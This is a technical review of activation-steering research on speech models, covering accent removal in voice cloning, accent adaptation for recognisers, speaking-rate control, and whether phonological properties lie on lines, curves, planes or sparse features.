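A voice-cloning system reads new text aloud in the voice of a short reference recording, and it usually copies the speaker's accent too. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, tried to remove a Mandarin accent while keeping the voice. They used Qwen3-TTS, a language model that generates speech tokens, which are codes for short stretches of sound. For every 80 milliseconds of speech, its 28-layer main network generates one token, and a smaller network then adds 15 more for acoustic detail.

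1. Take recordings of the same sentence by four American and four Mandarin speakers.
2. Use each recording as the reference while the model reads a different text aloud. The output normally has the accent of the reference speaker.
3. Average each layer's activations over the generated tokens, leaving out those for the reference recording and the text.
4. Subtract the average for the American references from the average for the Mandarin ones. This gives one accent vector per layer.
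5. When the model reads a new text in a Mandarin speaker's voice, subtract the vector from one layer's activation at every generated token. Then rescale the activation to its original length.

The two sides of the subtraction in step 4 use the same words but different speakers, so the vector could also contain differences between the two groups' voices. To reduce this effect, Yang and Hansen randomly altered the pitch, formants and frequency balance of about 70% of the reference recordings.

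If $a$ is the activation, $v$ the accent vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength, step 5 replaces $a$ with

$$(a - \alpha v)\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert a - \alpha v \rVert}.$$

Suppose the activation is $a = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the accent vector is $v = (3, 0)$. Subtracting $v$ at a strength of 1 gives (0, 4), which has length 4. Multiplying by 5/4 gives (0, 5), which restores the original length but also raises the second entry from 4 to 5, even though $v$ is zero there. Rescaling can therefore slightly change properties unrelated to accent.

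The table shows the results for layer 15, counting from 0, at a strength of 1. One network classified the accent, another compared the voice with the reference, and a speech recogniser measured the output's intelligibility.

| Model size and test speakers | Classified as American | Speaker similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, same four speakers | 0% → 97% | 0.85 → 0.73 | 4.0% → 2.6% |
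| 1.7 billion parameters, same four speakers | 1% → 89% | 0.84 → 0.76 | 3.4% → 2.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, new speakers | 0% → 49% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 56.4% → 32.4% |

Steering made the speech easier to recognise but less like the original voice. Doubling the strength reduced speaker similarity much further, and in the early layers it often stopped the model from finishing a sentence. Of the seven layers Yang and Hansen tried, the middle ones gave the best balance between removing the accent and keeping the voice.

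The accent scores may overstate how American the output sounds. The classifier learned to recognise American English from the same collection that supplied the four American speakers for the vector, so both could reflect those speakers' voices or recording conditions as well as their accent. When Yang and Hansen computed the vector from only 40 samples and left the voices unaltered, the share classified as American rose to 96% and speaker similarity fell to 0.70. Both changes would be expected if part of the vector pushed the output towards the American speakers' voices. The classifier also works poorly on the new speakers, since it labelled only 3% of their unsteered output as Mandarin-accented.

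As a check independent of the classifier, thirteen listeners compared the reference recordings with 20 unsteered and 20 steered outputs. They rated the steered outputs as clearly closer to an American accent. The steered voices scored a little lower on similarity to the reference, but still above 4.1 out of 5.

Yang and Hansen also argue that the automatic measure exaggerates the change of voice because it is sensitive to accent. When they removed the directions in which the average voice measurements for seven accents differ, the larger model's loss of similarity shrank by about a quarter. A speaker-verification test then accepted more than 95% of the steered outputs as the original speaker. But each accent's average came from only four people, so the removed directions also contain differences between those groups' voices. Removing them could hide a real shift towards the American speakers.

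The twelve layers after the steered one can all still access the accented reference recording. Adding the vector still changed the accent, so those layers do respond to it. Yang and Hansen did not test a random vector of the same length. In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) added random directions to Qwen3-TTS, and the acoustic properties they measured hardly changed. But they scaled each direction by how much activations normally vary along it, so their random vectors may have been shorter than an accent vector.

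### Helping a recogniser with accented speech

In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-Audio's 32-layer audio encoder with accent vectors to reduce transcription errors. For each of eight accents, they paired accented and standard recordings of the same sentences and subtracted the average activation for the accented recordings from the average for the standard ones. Adding this vector to the activations for accented speech should make the encoder's output to the language model more like its output for standard speech.

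To find suitable layers, they added the vector to one layer at a time and measured how much closer the encoder's output came to its output for a recording of the same sentence in standard speech. To allow for ordinary differences between speakers, they subtracted the gain that the same procedure produced for two speakers with the same accent. The resulting score was highest from layer 21 onwards, but steering reduced errors most in layers 15 to 19. A vector added near the end has few layers left to alter it, so it can bring the output closer to standard speech without helping the model recognise the words.

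Sun and colleagues computed the vectors from 80% of the speakers for each accent and tested them on the other 20%, with no sentence in both sets. The test results therefore could not come from a vector storing a test speaker's voice or the words of a test sentence. However, the non-native recordings include only four speakers per accent, so each of those accents was probably tested on about one person.

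The table compares steering with fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters.

| Accent | Error rate before | With steering | With fine-tuning | Pairs for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 26.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% | 197 |
| South African | 29.9% | 4.4% | 27.1% | 44 |
| Canadian | 37.3% | 3.5% | 32.6% | 51 |
| Northern Irish | 36.3% | 6.6% | 31.6% | 49 |
| Irish | 31.9% | 6.4% | 30.3% | 87 |
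| Arabic | 18.1% | 10.1% | 7.2% | 802 |
| Hindi | 14.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 790 |
| Spanish | 15.3% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 796 |

Steering did better than fine-tuning with few examples but worse than fine-tuning with about 800. The comparison may be uneven, since Sun and colleagues describe sampling 1,000 pairs per accent to compute each steering vector.

The test set probably exaggerates the benefit, because Qwen2-Audio had transcribed half of the recordings perfectly and made errors on the other half. If steering corrected 30% of the wrong transcripts and spoiled 10% of the right ones, the number of wrong transcripts would fall from 100 to 80 in a balanced set of 200, but rise from 20 to 32 in an ordinary set of 200 with 20 wrong transcripts. Sun and colleagues also tried four steering strengths in each of the 32 layers and mention no separate recordings for choosing among these 128 settings.

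The Canadian result is especially hard to attribute to accent. If half of the transcripts had no errors, the other half must have had an error rate of about 75% to produce the 37.3% average. A Canadian accent is unlikely to cause so many errors in clear read speech. Qwen2-Audio may have made errors unrelated to accent, such as adding words that weren't spoken, and the vector may have corrected them. Steering with a vector between two groups of speakers with the same accent would help to test this, but Sun and colleagues used such vectors only to choose layers.

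*How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (Herron, Colagrande and colleagues, 2026) found that differences of means barely helped three other recognisers, even when the best layer and strength were picked after seeing the results. The researchers attribute the failure to not matching the sentences on the two sides. But they also tested on each speaker's ordinary recordings instead of a set balanced by errors, which could explain part of the difference from Sun and colleagues' results.

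Herron and colleagues also trained vectors directly to reduce transcription errors, and these worked much better. On commands to a smart speaker, the best ones cut Whisper small's character error rate from 3.9% to 2.7%. Vectors trained on a random mix of speakers achieved most of this gain, with a rate of 2.9%. The trained vectors may therefore adapt Whisper mainly to short commands and the dataset's transcription style, so their success does not show that an accent has its own direction.

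### Speaking rate as a cleaner case

Like accent, speaking rate is a property of a whole utterance, but it is much easier to isolate because software can speed up or slow down a recording without changing its pitch, speaker or words. No comparable tool changes only a person's accent. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) made slow and fast versions of 500 recordings, ran all three versions through a speech generator, and subtracted the average activations for the slow versions from those for the fast versions. When they used naturally slow and fast speech instead, the two averages were only a sixth as far apart.

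They compared adding the vector with a method called clamping, which sets the activation's position along the direction to a fixed value. If $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $s$ the activation's current position along it and $s^*$ the target, clamping replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h + (s^* - s)\,\hat{v}.$$

Clamping the first entry of the activation (3, 4) from the rescaling example to 0 gives (0, 4), and clamping again changes nothing. Subtracting (3, 0) also gives (0, 4), but subtracting it again gives (−3, 4). Repetition matters because a speech generator uses the tokens it has already produced to generate the next ones. Once those tokens encode slow speech, the next activation may already lean towards slow speech, and adding the slow-speech vector pushes it further.

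Qwen3-TTS normally spoke 3.5 words per second. When Verdini and colleagues added a strong vector for slow speech, the model failed to finish 92% of its recordings, and the word error rate reached 86%. With clamping at the same setting, it spoke 2.1 words per second, finished every recording and had a word error rate of 9%, though speaker similarity still fell from 0.71 to 0.52. Restoring the activation's original length, as Yang and Hansen do, did not fix the problems with adding the vector. At moderate settings both methods usually worked, and for faster speech in another generator, CosyVoice2, adding caused fewer errors than clamping.

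Listeners compared moderately steered speech with unsteered speech that software had stretched to the same speed. They preferred the steered version in 48% of comparisons and the stretched one in 41%, so steering can change the speaking rate without making the speech sound worse than a standard tool does.

A probe could distinguish slow from fast speech in nearly every layer of the three generators, but steering changed the speech rate only in layers near the middle. In the other layers where the probe worked, speech rate was linear in the "measurement" sense but not in the "intervention" sense.

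### From whole accents to single phones

Applying the same vector throughout a sentence suits speaking rate, because every part of a slower sentence can take longer. But changing an accent should affect only some sounds. For example, the vector that turns [s] into the first sound of *think* should not change the [s] in *sink*. Yang and Hansen still subtract the same vector throughout, so the later layers must determine which sounds change, perhaps using the text.

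The vector is unlikely to be just an average of separate corrections. Suppose an accent shifts ten equally common groups of sounds, each by a length of 1 in a direction perpendicular to the others. The average shift has a length of only 0.1 along each direction, so subtracting it would undo a tenth of each shift. Yet Yang and Hansen removed most of the accent, according to their classifier, with a strength of 1. The vector probably contains a signal common to all the tokens, such as a general setting for an American accent, although later layers could also amplify small corrections. If that signal is a general accent setting, successful steering does not show that each sound in the accent has its own direction.

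Editing accent outside a running generator has been less effective. In *Partial Accent-Control Editing in Frozen Speech Representations for Accent Conversion*, Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2026) moved WavLM's activations only along directions that predict accent, then turned them into audio. A classifier recognised the target accent in 4.4% of the results. Blending in activations from similar sounds by speakers with the target accent raised this to 39.0%, but speaker similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The blended activations could correct each sound differently, but they also added characteristics of the other speakers' voices.

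No published study appears to have added a shared phonological vector to single phones inside a speech generator. Lee, Stitsyuk and colleagues did something similar with an older system, Tacotron 2 (*Counterfactual Activation Editing for Post-hoc Prosody and Mispronunciation Correction in TTS Models*, 2025). They trained a classifier to predict the sound of each letter from its activation, then adjusted the activations in small steps until the predictions matched a recording of the correct pronunciation. On 78 sentences with difficult words, the phone error rate fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. The later parts of Tacotron 2 therefore use these activations to pronounce individual letters. But each letter received its own correction, so the experiment does not test whether one voicing vector would work for both [p] and [t].

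In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) applied a shared vector to only the last word of an utterance, where English speakers often raise their pitch for a question and lower it for a statement. Their vectors came from recordings of the same people saying the same sentences with different melodies. In two generators, steering switched 56% to 72% of recordings between rising and falling pitch. It seldom produced the exact melody they wanted, and at most 2% of the questions steered towards a statement reached the fall typical of a statement.

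A similar experiment could test voicing. Researchers could compute a voicing vector from Qwen3-TTS's activations, add it only while the model generates the [p] in *pat*, and ask listeners whether they hear *bat*. Adding the same vector at the [t] instead should give *pad*. Timing the addition would be difficult because one 80-millisecond token can cover a whole consonant and part of the vowel next to it.

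## Rival accounts: curved, multidimensional and sparse representations

Moving activations along a straight line can change a sound or a script, but the model may still represent that property in another way. A graded property such as vowel height could lie along a curve, and a choice among several options could be spread over a plane. Each activation could also combine a few specific features from a large set. Researchers developed these ideas mostly on text models, and the evidence from speech models is less direct.

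### A graded property on a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that the values of a property form a continuous shape in activation space, called a representation manifold. A property that runs between two extremes would form a curve, and a cyclical one would form a loop. In one of OpenAI's text embedding models, colour names formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century formed a winding curve, and the rank correlation between a year and its position along the curve was over 0.99. Later years were spaced further apart than earlier ones.

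Suppose that vowel height lay on a quarter circle of radius 1, with the low vowel [æ] at (1, 0) and the high vowel [i] at (0, 1). A mid vowel such as [ɛ] would be halfway along the arc, at (0.71, 0.71). The midpoint of the straight line from [æ] to [i] is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71.$$

Adding half of [i] − [æ] to [æ] would give a point 0.29 inside the curve, where there are no real vowels, so the activation would be unlike that of any vowel. A linear probe would not reveal the problem, because subtracting the first entry from the second gives −1 for [æ], 0 for [ɛ] and 1 for [i], which is the right order.

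Modell and colleagues suggest that networks represent properties along curves because this lets later layers compute more from simple weighted sums. In the example, the two entries add up to 1 for [æ], 1.41 for [ɛ] and 1 for [i], so a linear probe with a threshold of 1.2 on the sum picks out the mid vowel. If the vowels lay on a straight line, no linear probe could separate the middle one from both ends. Training a linear probe to separate mid vowels from high and low ones would therefore test for a curve in WavLM. The vowels would have to match in rounding, length and tenseness, because a difference in any of these could also make the mid vowels stand out.

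Most of Choi and colleagues' measurements cannot distinguish this curve from a line. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (0.5, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.71) have a similarity of 1. The cosine between the high and low vectors would be −1 if the three vowels were evenly spaced on a line and −0.96 if they were evenly spaced on the quarter circle.

Their acoustic results also fit both accounts. Adding [i] − [æ] to [æ] at a strength of λ gives (1 − λ, λ). The angle of this point from the first axis is 45° at a strength of 0.5, 90° at 1 and 129° at 5, and it never reaches 135°. If the vocoder's rendering of height depended on this angle, the first formant would keep falling as the strength increased, giving a perfect rank correlation, but the curve would level off at large strengths. Choi and colleagues observed levelling off for some consonant features, although they attribute it to physical limits on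 the sounds.

The results count against a tightly curled shape. On a full loop, a single vector would raise the first formant of some vowels and lower that of others, but the high and low vectors shifted it fairly consistently across vowels. A gentle bend remains possible. Researchers could test for one by synthesising a series of vowels that differ only in the first formant, running WavLM on them, and measuring how far the middle activations lie from the straight line between the activations at the two ends.

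They should also avoid first scaling the activations to length 1, as Modell and colleagues did for the years in GPT-2. Scaling turns any straight line that misses the origin into an arc. In the example, it would move (0.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 0.71) and turn a straight line into the quarter circle. Scaling cannot create loops or curves that wind through three dimensions, so it does not explain Modell and colleagues' main findings.

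Some earlier speech research uses the word "manifold" differently. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) uses it for the cloud of activations for one phoneme or word, and measures how easily flat boundaries separate the clouds. This measurement tests whether a linear probe can tell the categories apart, but provides little evidence about whether vowel height follows a line or a curve.

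### Choices that need more than one axis

A property can also vary in several directions at once. In the version of the linear hypothesis that Modell and colleagues use, an activation is still a sum of parts, but each part can point anywhere within its own subspace:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x), \qquad v_f(x) \in V_f.$$

Here $\rho_f(x)$ measures how strongly property $f$ is present in the input $x$, $V_f$ is the subspace for that property, and $v_f(x)$ is a unit vector that depends on the property's value. If $v_f(x)$ is the same for every input, the property has a single direction.

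Place of articulation may need a plane. For [k], the speaker blocks the air at the back of the mouth, further back than for [p] or [t]. The three consonants could lie on one axis from front to back, with [p] at 0, [t] at 1 and [k] at 2. Adding [p] − [t] to [k] would then give 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, which is [t]. Alternatively, a model could treat them as three equally different options and place them at the corners of a triangle, with [k] at (0, 0), [t] at (1, 0) and [p] at (0.5, 0.87). The same sum would then be

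$$(0, 0) + (0.5,\ 0.87) - (1, 0) = (-0.5,\ 0.87),$$

which is 1 unit from [k], 1 unit from [p] and 1.73 units from [t]. The edit would leave the sound between [k] and [p]. Resynthesising edited recordings of [k] could therefore help to show which arrangement WavLM uses.

Successful analogies such as [b] − [d] = [p] − [t] suggest that voiced and voiceless stops share the same arrangement of places, but that arrangement could be a line or a triangle. PanPhon also describes place with several features, including labial, coronal and anterior, so Choi and colleagues' version of the linear account already allows more than one axis. The plane conflicts only with the idea that place has a single vector.

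Bharadwaj and colleagues use separate + and − channels, so phones marked 0 don't have to lie between those marked + and those marked −. But the split alone does not show that the three groups form a triangle.

Llama, a text model, seems to represent vowels along at least two axes. McLaughlin and colleagues plotted its vectors for speech sounds along the two directions in which the vectors varied most. The vowels formed a distorted version of the linguist's chart of vowel height and backness, with [a] at the wrong end of the front vowels. Two-dimensional plots can hide further structure, though. Modell and colleagues found that the months of the year in Mistral 7B, another text model, form a shape that bends through a third dimension, although it had looked roughly circular in a two-dimensional plot.

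The Serbian experiments could not reveal a plane because they compared only two scripts, and the difference between two averages is always a single vector. The experiments with borrowed vectors are more informative. If Devanagari, Cyrillic and Latin formed a triangle, adding the Serbian vector (Latin minus Cyrillic) to Hindi would leave the activation as far from Latin as from Devanagari, like [k] in the example above. A vector computed from Hindi itself should then work much better.

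Shim and colleagues' results only partly match this prediction. Recomputing the vector helped greatly with Japanese and Korean, which supports the triangle. It barely helped with Hindi, as if the model had a direction towards Latin that worked from any starting script. Gurgurov and colleagues' results for text models are clearer. Their averaged vector could switch many scripts to Latin, but it could not select a particular script when switching from Latin, because that choice would take more dimensions.

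### A long list of specific features

The sparse account starts from the idea that a model represents far more features than its activations have entries. This can work if only a few features are active at a time, because their directions then seldom interfere. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn these features from a model's activations. It converts an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

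$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps only the active features, and each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

The rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, so the sparse account is linear too. It differs from the phonological account in which directions it treats as basic. A voicing vector could be a mixture of many specific features, because subtracting one average from another gives

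$$v \approx \sum_j \left(\bar{f}_j^{\,\text{voiced}} - \bar{f}_j^{\,\text{voiceless}}\right) d_j,$$

where each $\bar{f}_j$ is a feature's average value in one group. The vector could therefore steer a sound even if no single feature represented voicing.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every encoder layer of HuBERT-base and Whisper small, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 features, eight times the dimension of the activations, with about 50 active per frame. They labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. In the last layer, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT.

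This measure is lenient because a frame counts as correct if any active feature has the right label, even if others have wrong ones. If 50 active features had random labels from a set of 40 phonemes, about 72% of frames would still count as correct. The threshold for counting a feature as active would lower this figure, but the scores don't show that one feature identifies each phoneme.

To see how many features are needed to identify a vowel, Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five people saying the names of English letters. They ranked the features by how much they helped to identify the letter A, then deleted them in that order. Deleting the first 1,152 features, or 19%, almost entirely erased A. Recognition of the other vowels did not decline until they had deleted more than 27%. The abstract combines these figures into a claim that erasing a concept takes 19–27% of features, but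 the 27% refers to the effect on other vowels.

The gap between 19% and 27% is evidence that the vowels partly use separate features. The large number of features needed counts against the idea that each speech sound has only a few of its own. Aparin and colleagues note that deleting only tens of SAE features can remove some concepts from text models, and they conclude that phonetic information is more redundant and more widely distributed. However, deleting 19% would remove only about nine of the 50 active features in a typical frame if all features were equally common. The test also concerned letter names, not a phonological feature such as height, and the name of A is a vowel that changes as the speaker says it.

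The features an SAE finds also vary between training runs. Between two SAEs trained on the same HuBERT layer from different random starting points, 51% of features matched closely in layer 12 but only 7% in layer 1. No more than 3% matched between HuBERT and Whisper. Individual SAE features may therefore depend on how the SAE was trained as well as on how the speech model works.

In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on CosyVoice3, which generates speech with a language model. They used Gemini to describe each feature from the text or sound that activated it most. Some features responded to particular phonemes, and one responded to the sequence "ohl" in both text and speech.

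They then tested whether the descriptions could identify new examples, using AUROC, the probability that a true example scores higher than an unrelated one (0.5 is chance). Descriptions based on text scored 0.92, but those based on audio scored only 0.65. The same Gemini model wrote and tested the descriptions, so shared mistakes could have raised the scores.

Koriagin and colleagues changed single features in CosyVoice3. Changing one raised the probability of laughter, as estimated by a classifier, from 0.02 to 0.79. Changing another altered the speaker's apparent gender, and changing a third lengthened the voiced speech from 4.0 seconds to 10.6 or shortened it to 2.8. These results support the sparse account for properties of a whole voice or utterance. The researchers did not steer a phoneme or a phonological feature, so their results don't show whether one feature could turn [p] into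 [b].

The sparse and phonological accounts make different predictions if [b], [p], [d] and [t] each have their own features with unrelated directions. The differences [b] − [p] and [d] − [t] would then not be parallel, although a model could still pass an analogy test if the two phones in each pair were close together. Choi and colleagues' offset test counts against this version of the sparse account, as does WavLM's success with phones that are missing from English. But phone-specific features could also follow a phonological pattern, with the direction for [b] differing from that for [p] in the same way as [d] differs from [t]. Running the offset test on the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ would check this directly.

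### When the difference of means steers unreliably

A difference of means can be computed for any two groups, whether or not a line describes the property well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined when steering vectors computed this way fail in Llama 2 7B Chat. He tested 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, each with two possible answers. For each set, he computed a vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 new questions. He measured the average effect of steering and how often it pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

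Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual pairs pointed in a similar direction to their average, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the vector. Changing the form of the prompts used to compute a vector changed its direction but had little effect on its overall performance.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. A curved representation would have this effect. On the quarter circle, the step from [æ] to [ɛ] and the step from [ɛ] to [i] have a cosine of 0.71, whereas on a line it would be 1. But the differences can also point in different directions because the pairs are noisy, or because a set of questions mixes several behaviours that each have a straight direction. Low agreement between the differences is therefore a sign that the steering vector may be unreliable,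 but it does not show which rival account is correct.

The measurements should carry over to speech because they use only the geometry of activations. In Braun's experiments, the vectors for the most steerable behaviours also stabilised with the fewest examples. Script vectors fit this pattern, since one clip is almost enough to compute them. Phonological vectors look less uniform, because vectors computed from single pairs of phones match the full vector only moderately. Braun's results do not include a cutoff for how close a match is enough.

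In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's text model. Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the final score 0. The table also shows how well each method detected a concept in a text.

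| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means was among the best methods for detection but was far worse than prompting at steering. The linear probe detected concepts equally well but hardly steered at all. A direction can therefore satisfy the "measurement" sense of linearity well and the "intervention" sense poorly. SAEs did worse than the difference of means on both tasks, although Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to poor descriptions of the SAE features.

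Prompting may not have the same advantage in speech models. The Gemma models in the test were trained to follow instructions, but Whisper was not, and steering often matched or beat prompting at controlling which script it wrote in. WavLM accepts no text prompts. Adding a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge to a fluent answer is also more open-ended than changing the script of a transcript whose words the audio already determines.

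Whisper, a speech model, sometimes writes fluent sentences when the audio contains only noise. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering with SAE features reduced this error more consistently than adding a difference of means to the encoder's activations. This reverses the earlier ranking of the two methods. With SAE features, the error rate on recordings without speech fell from 73% to 14% for Whisper small and from 87% to 27% for large-v3.

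The results may have reversed because Wu and colleagues steered with one SAE feature per concept, while the Whisper experiment used a classifier to choose a set of features and changed them together. The Whisper task was to suppress false speech in general, so the result doesn't show that SAE features would control voicing or script better than the vectors in the earlier experiments.

Adding Braun's count of failures to those experiments would be useful. Suppose that adding a voicing vector makes 80% of consonants more voiced by 1.5 units and the other 20% less voiced by 1 unit. The average gain of 1 unit looks like success, even though one consonant in five moved the wrong way. Choi and colleagues pool thousands of phones in their correlations, which could obscure such cases. Reporting the share that moved the wrong way, separately for [p], [t] and other consonants, would show which consonants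 a single voicing direction fails for.
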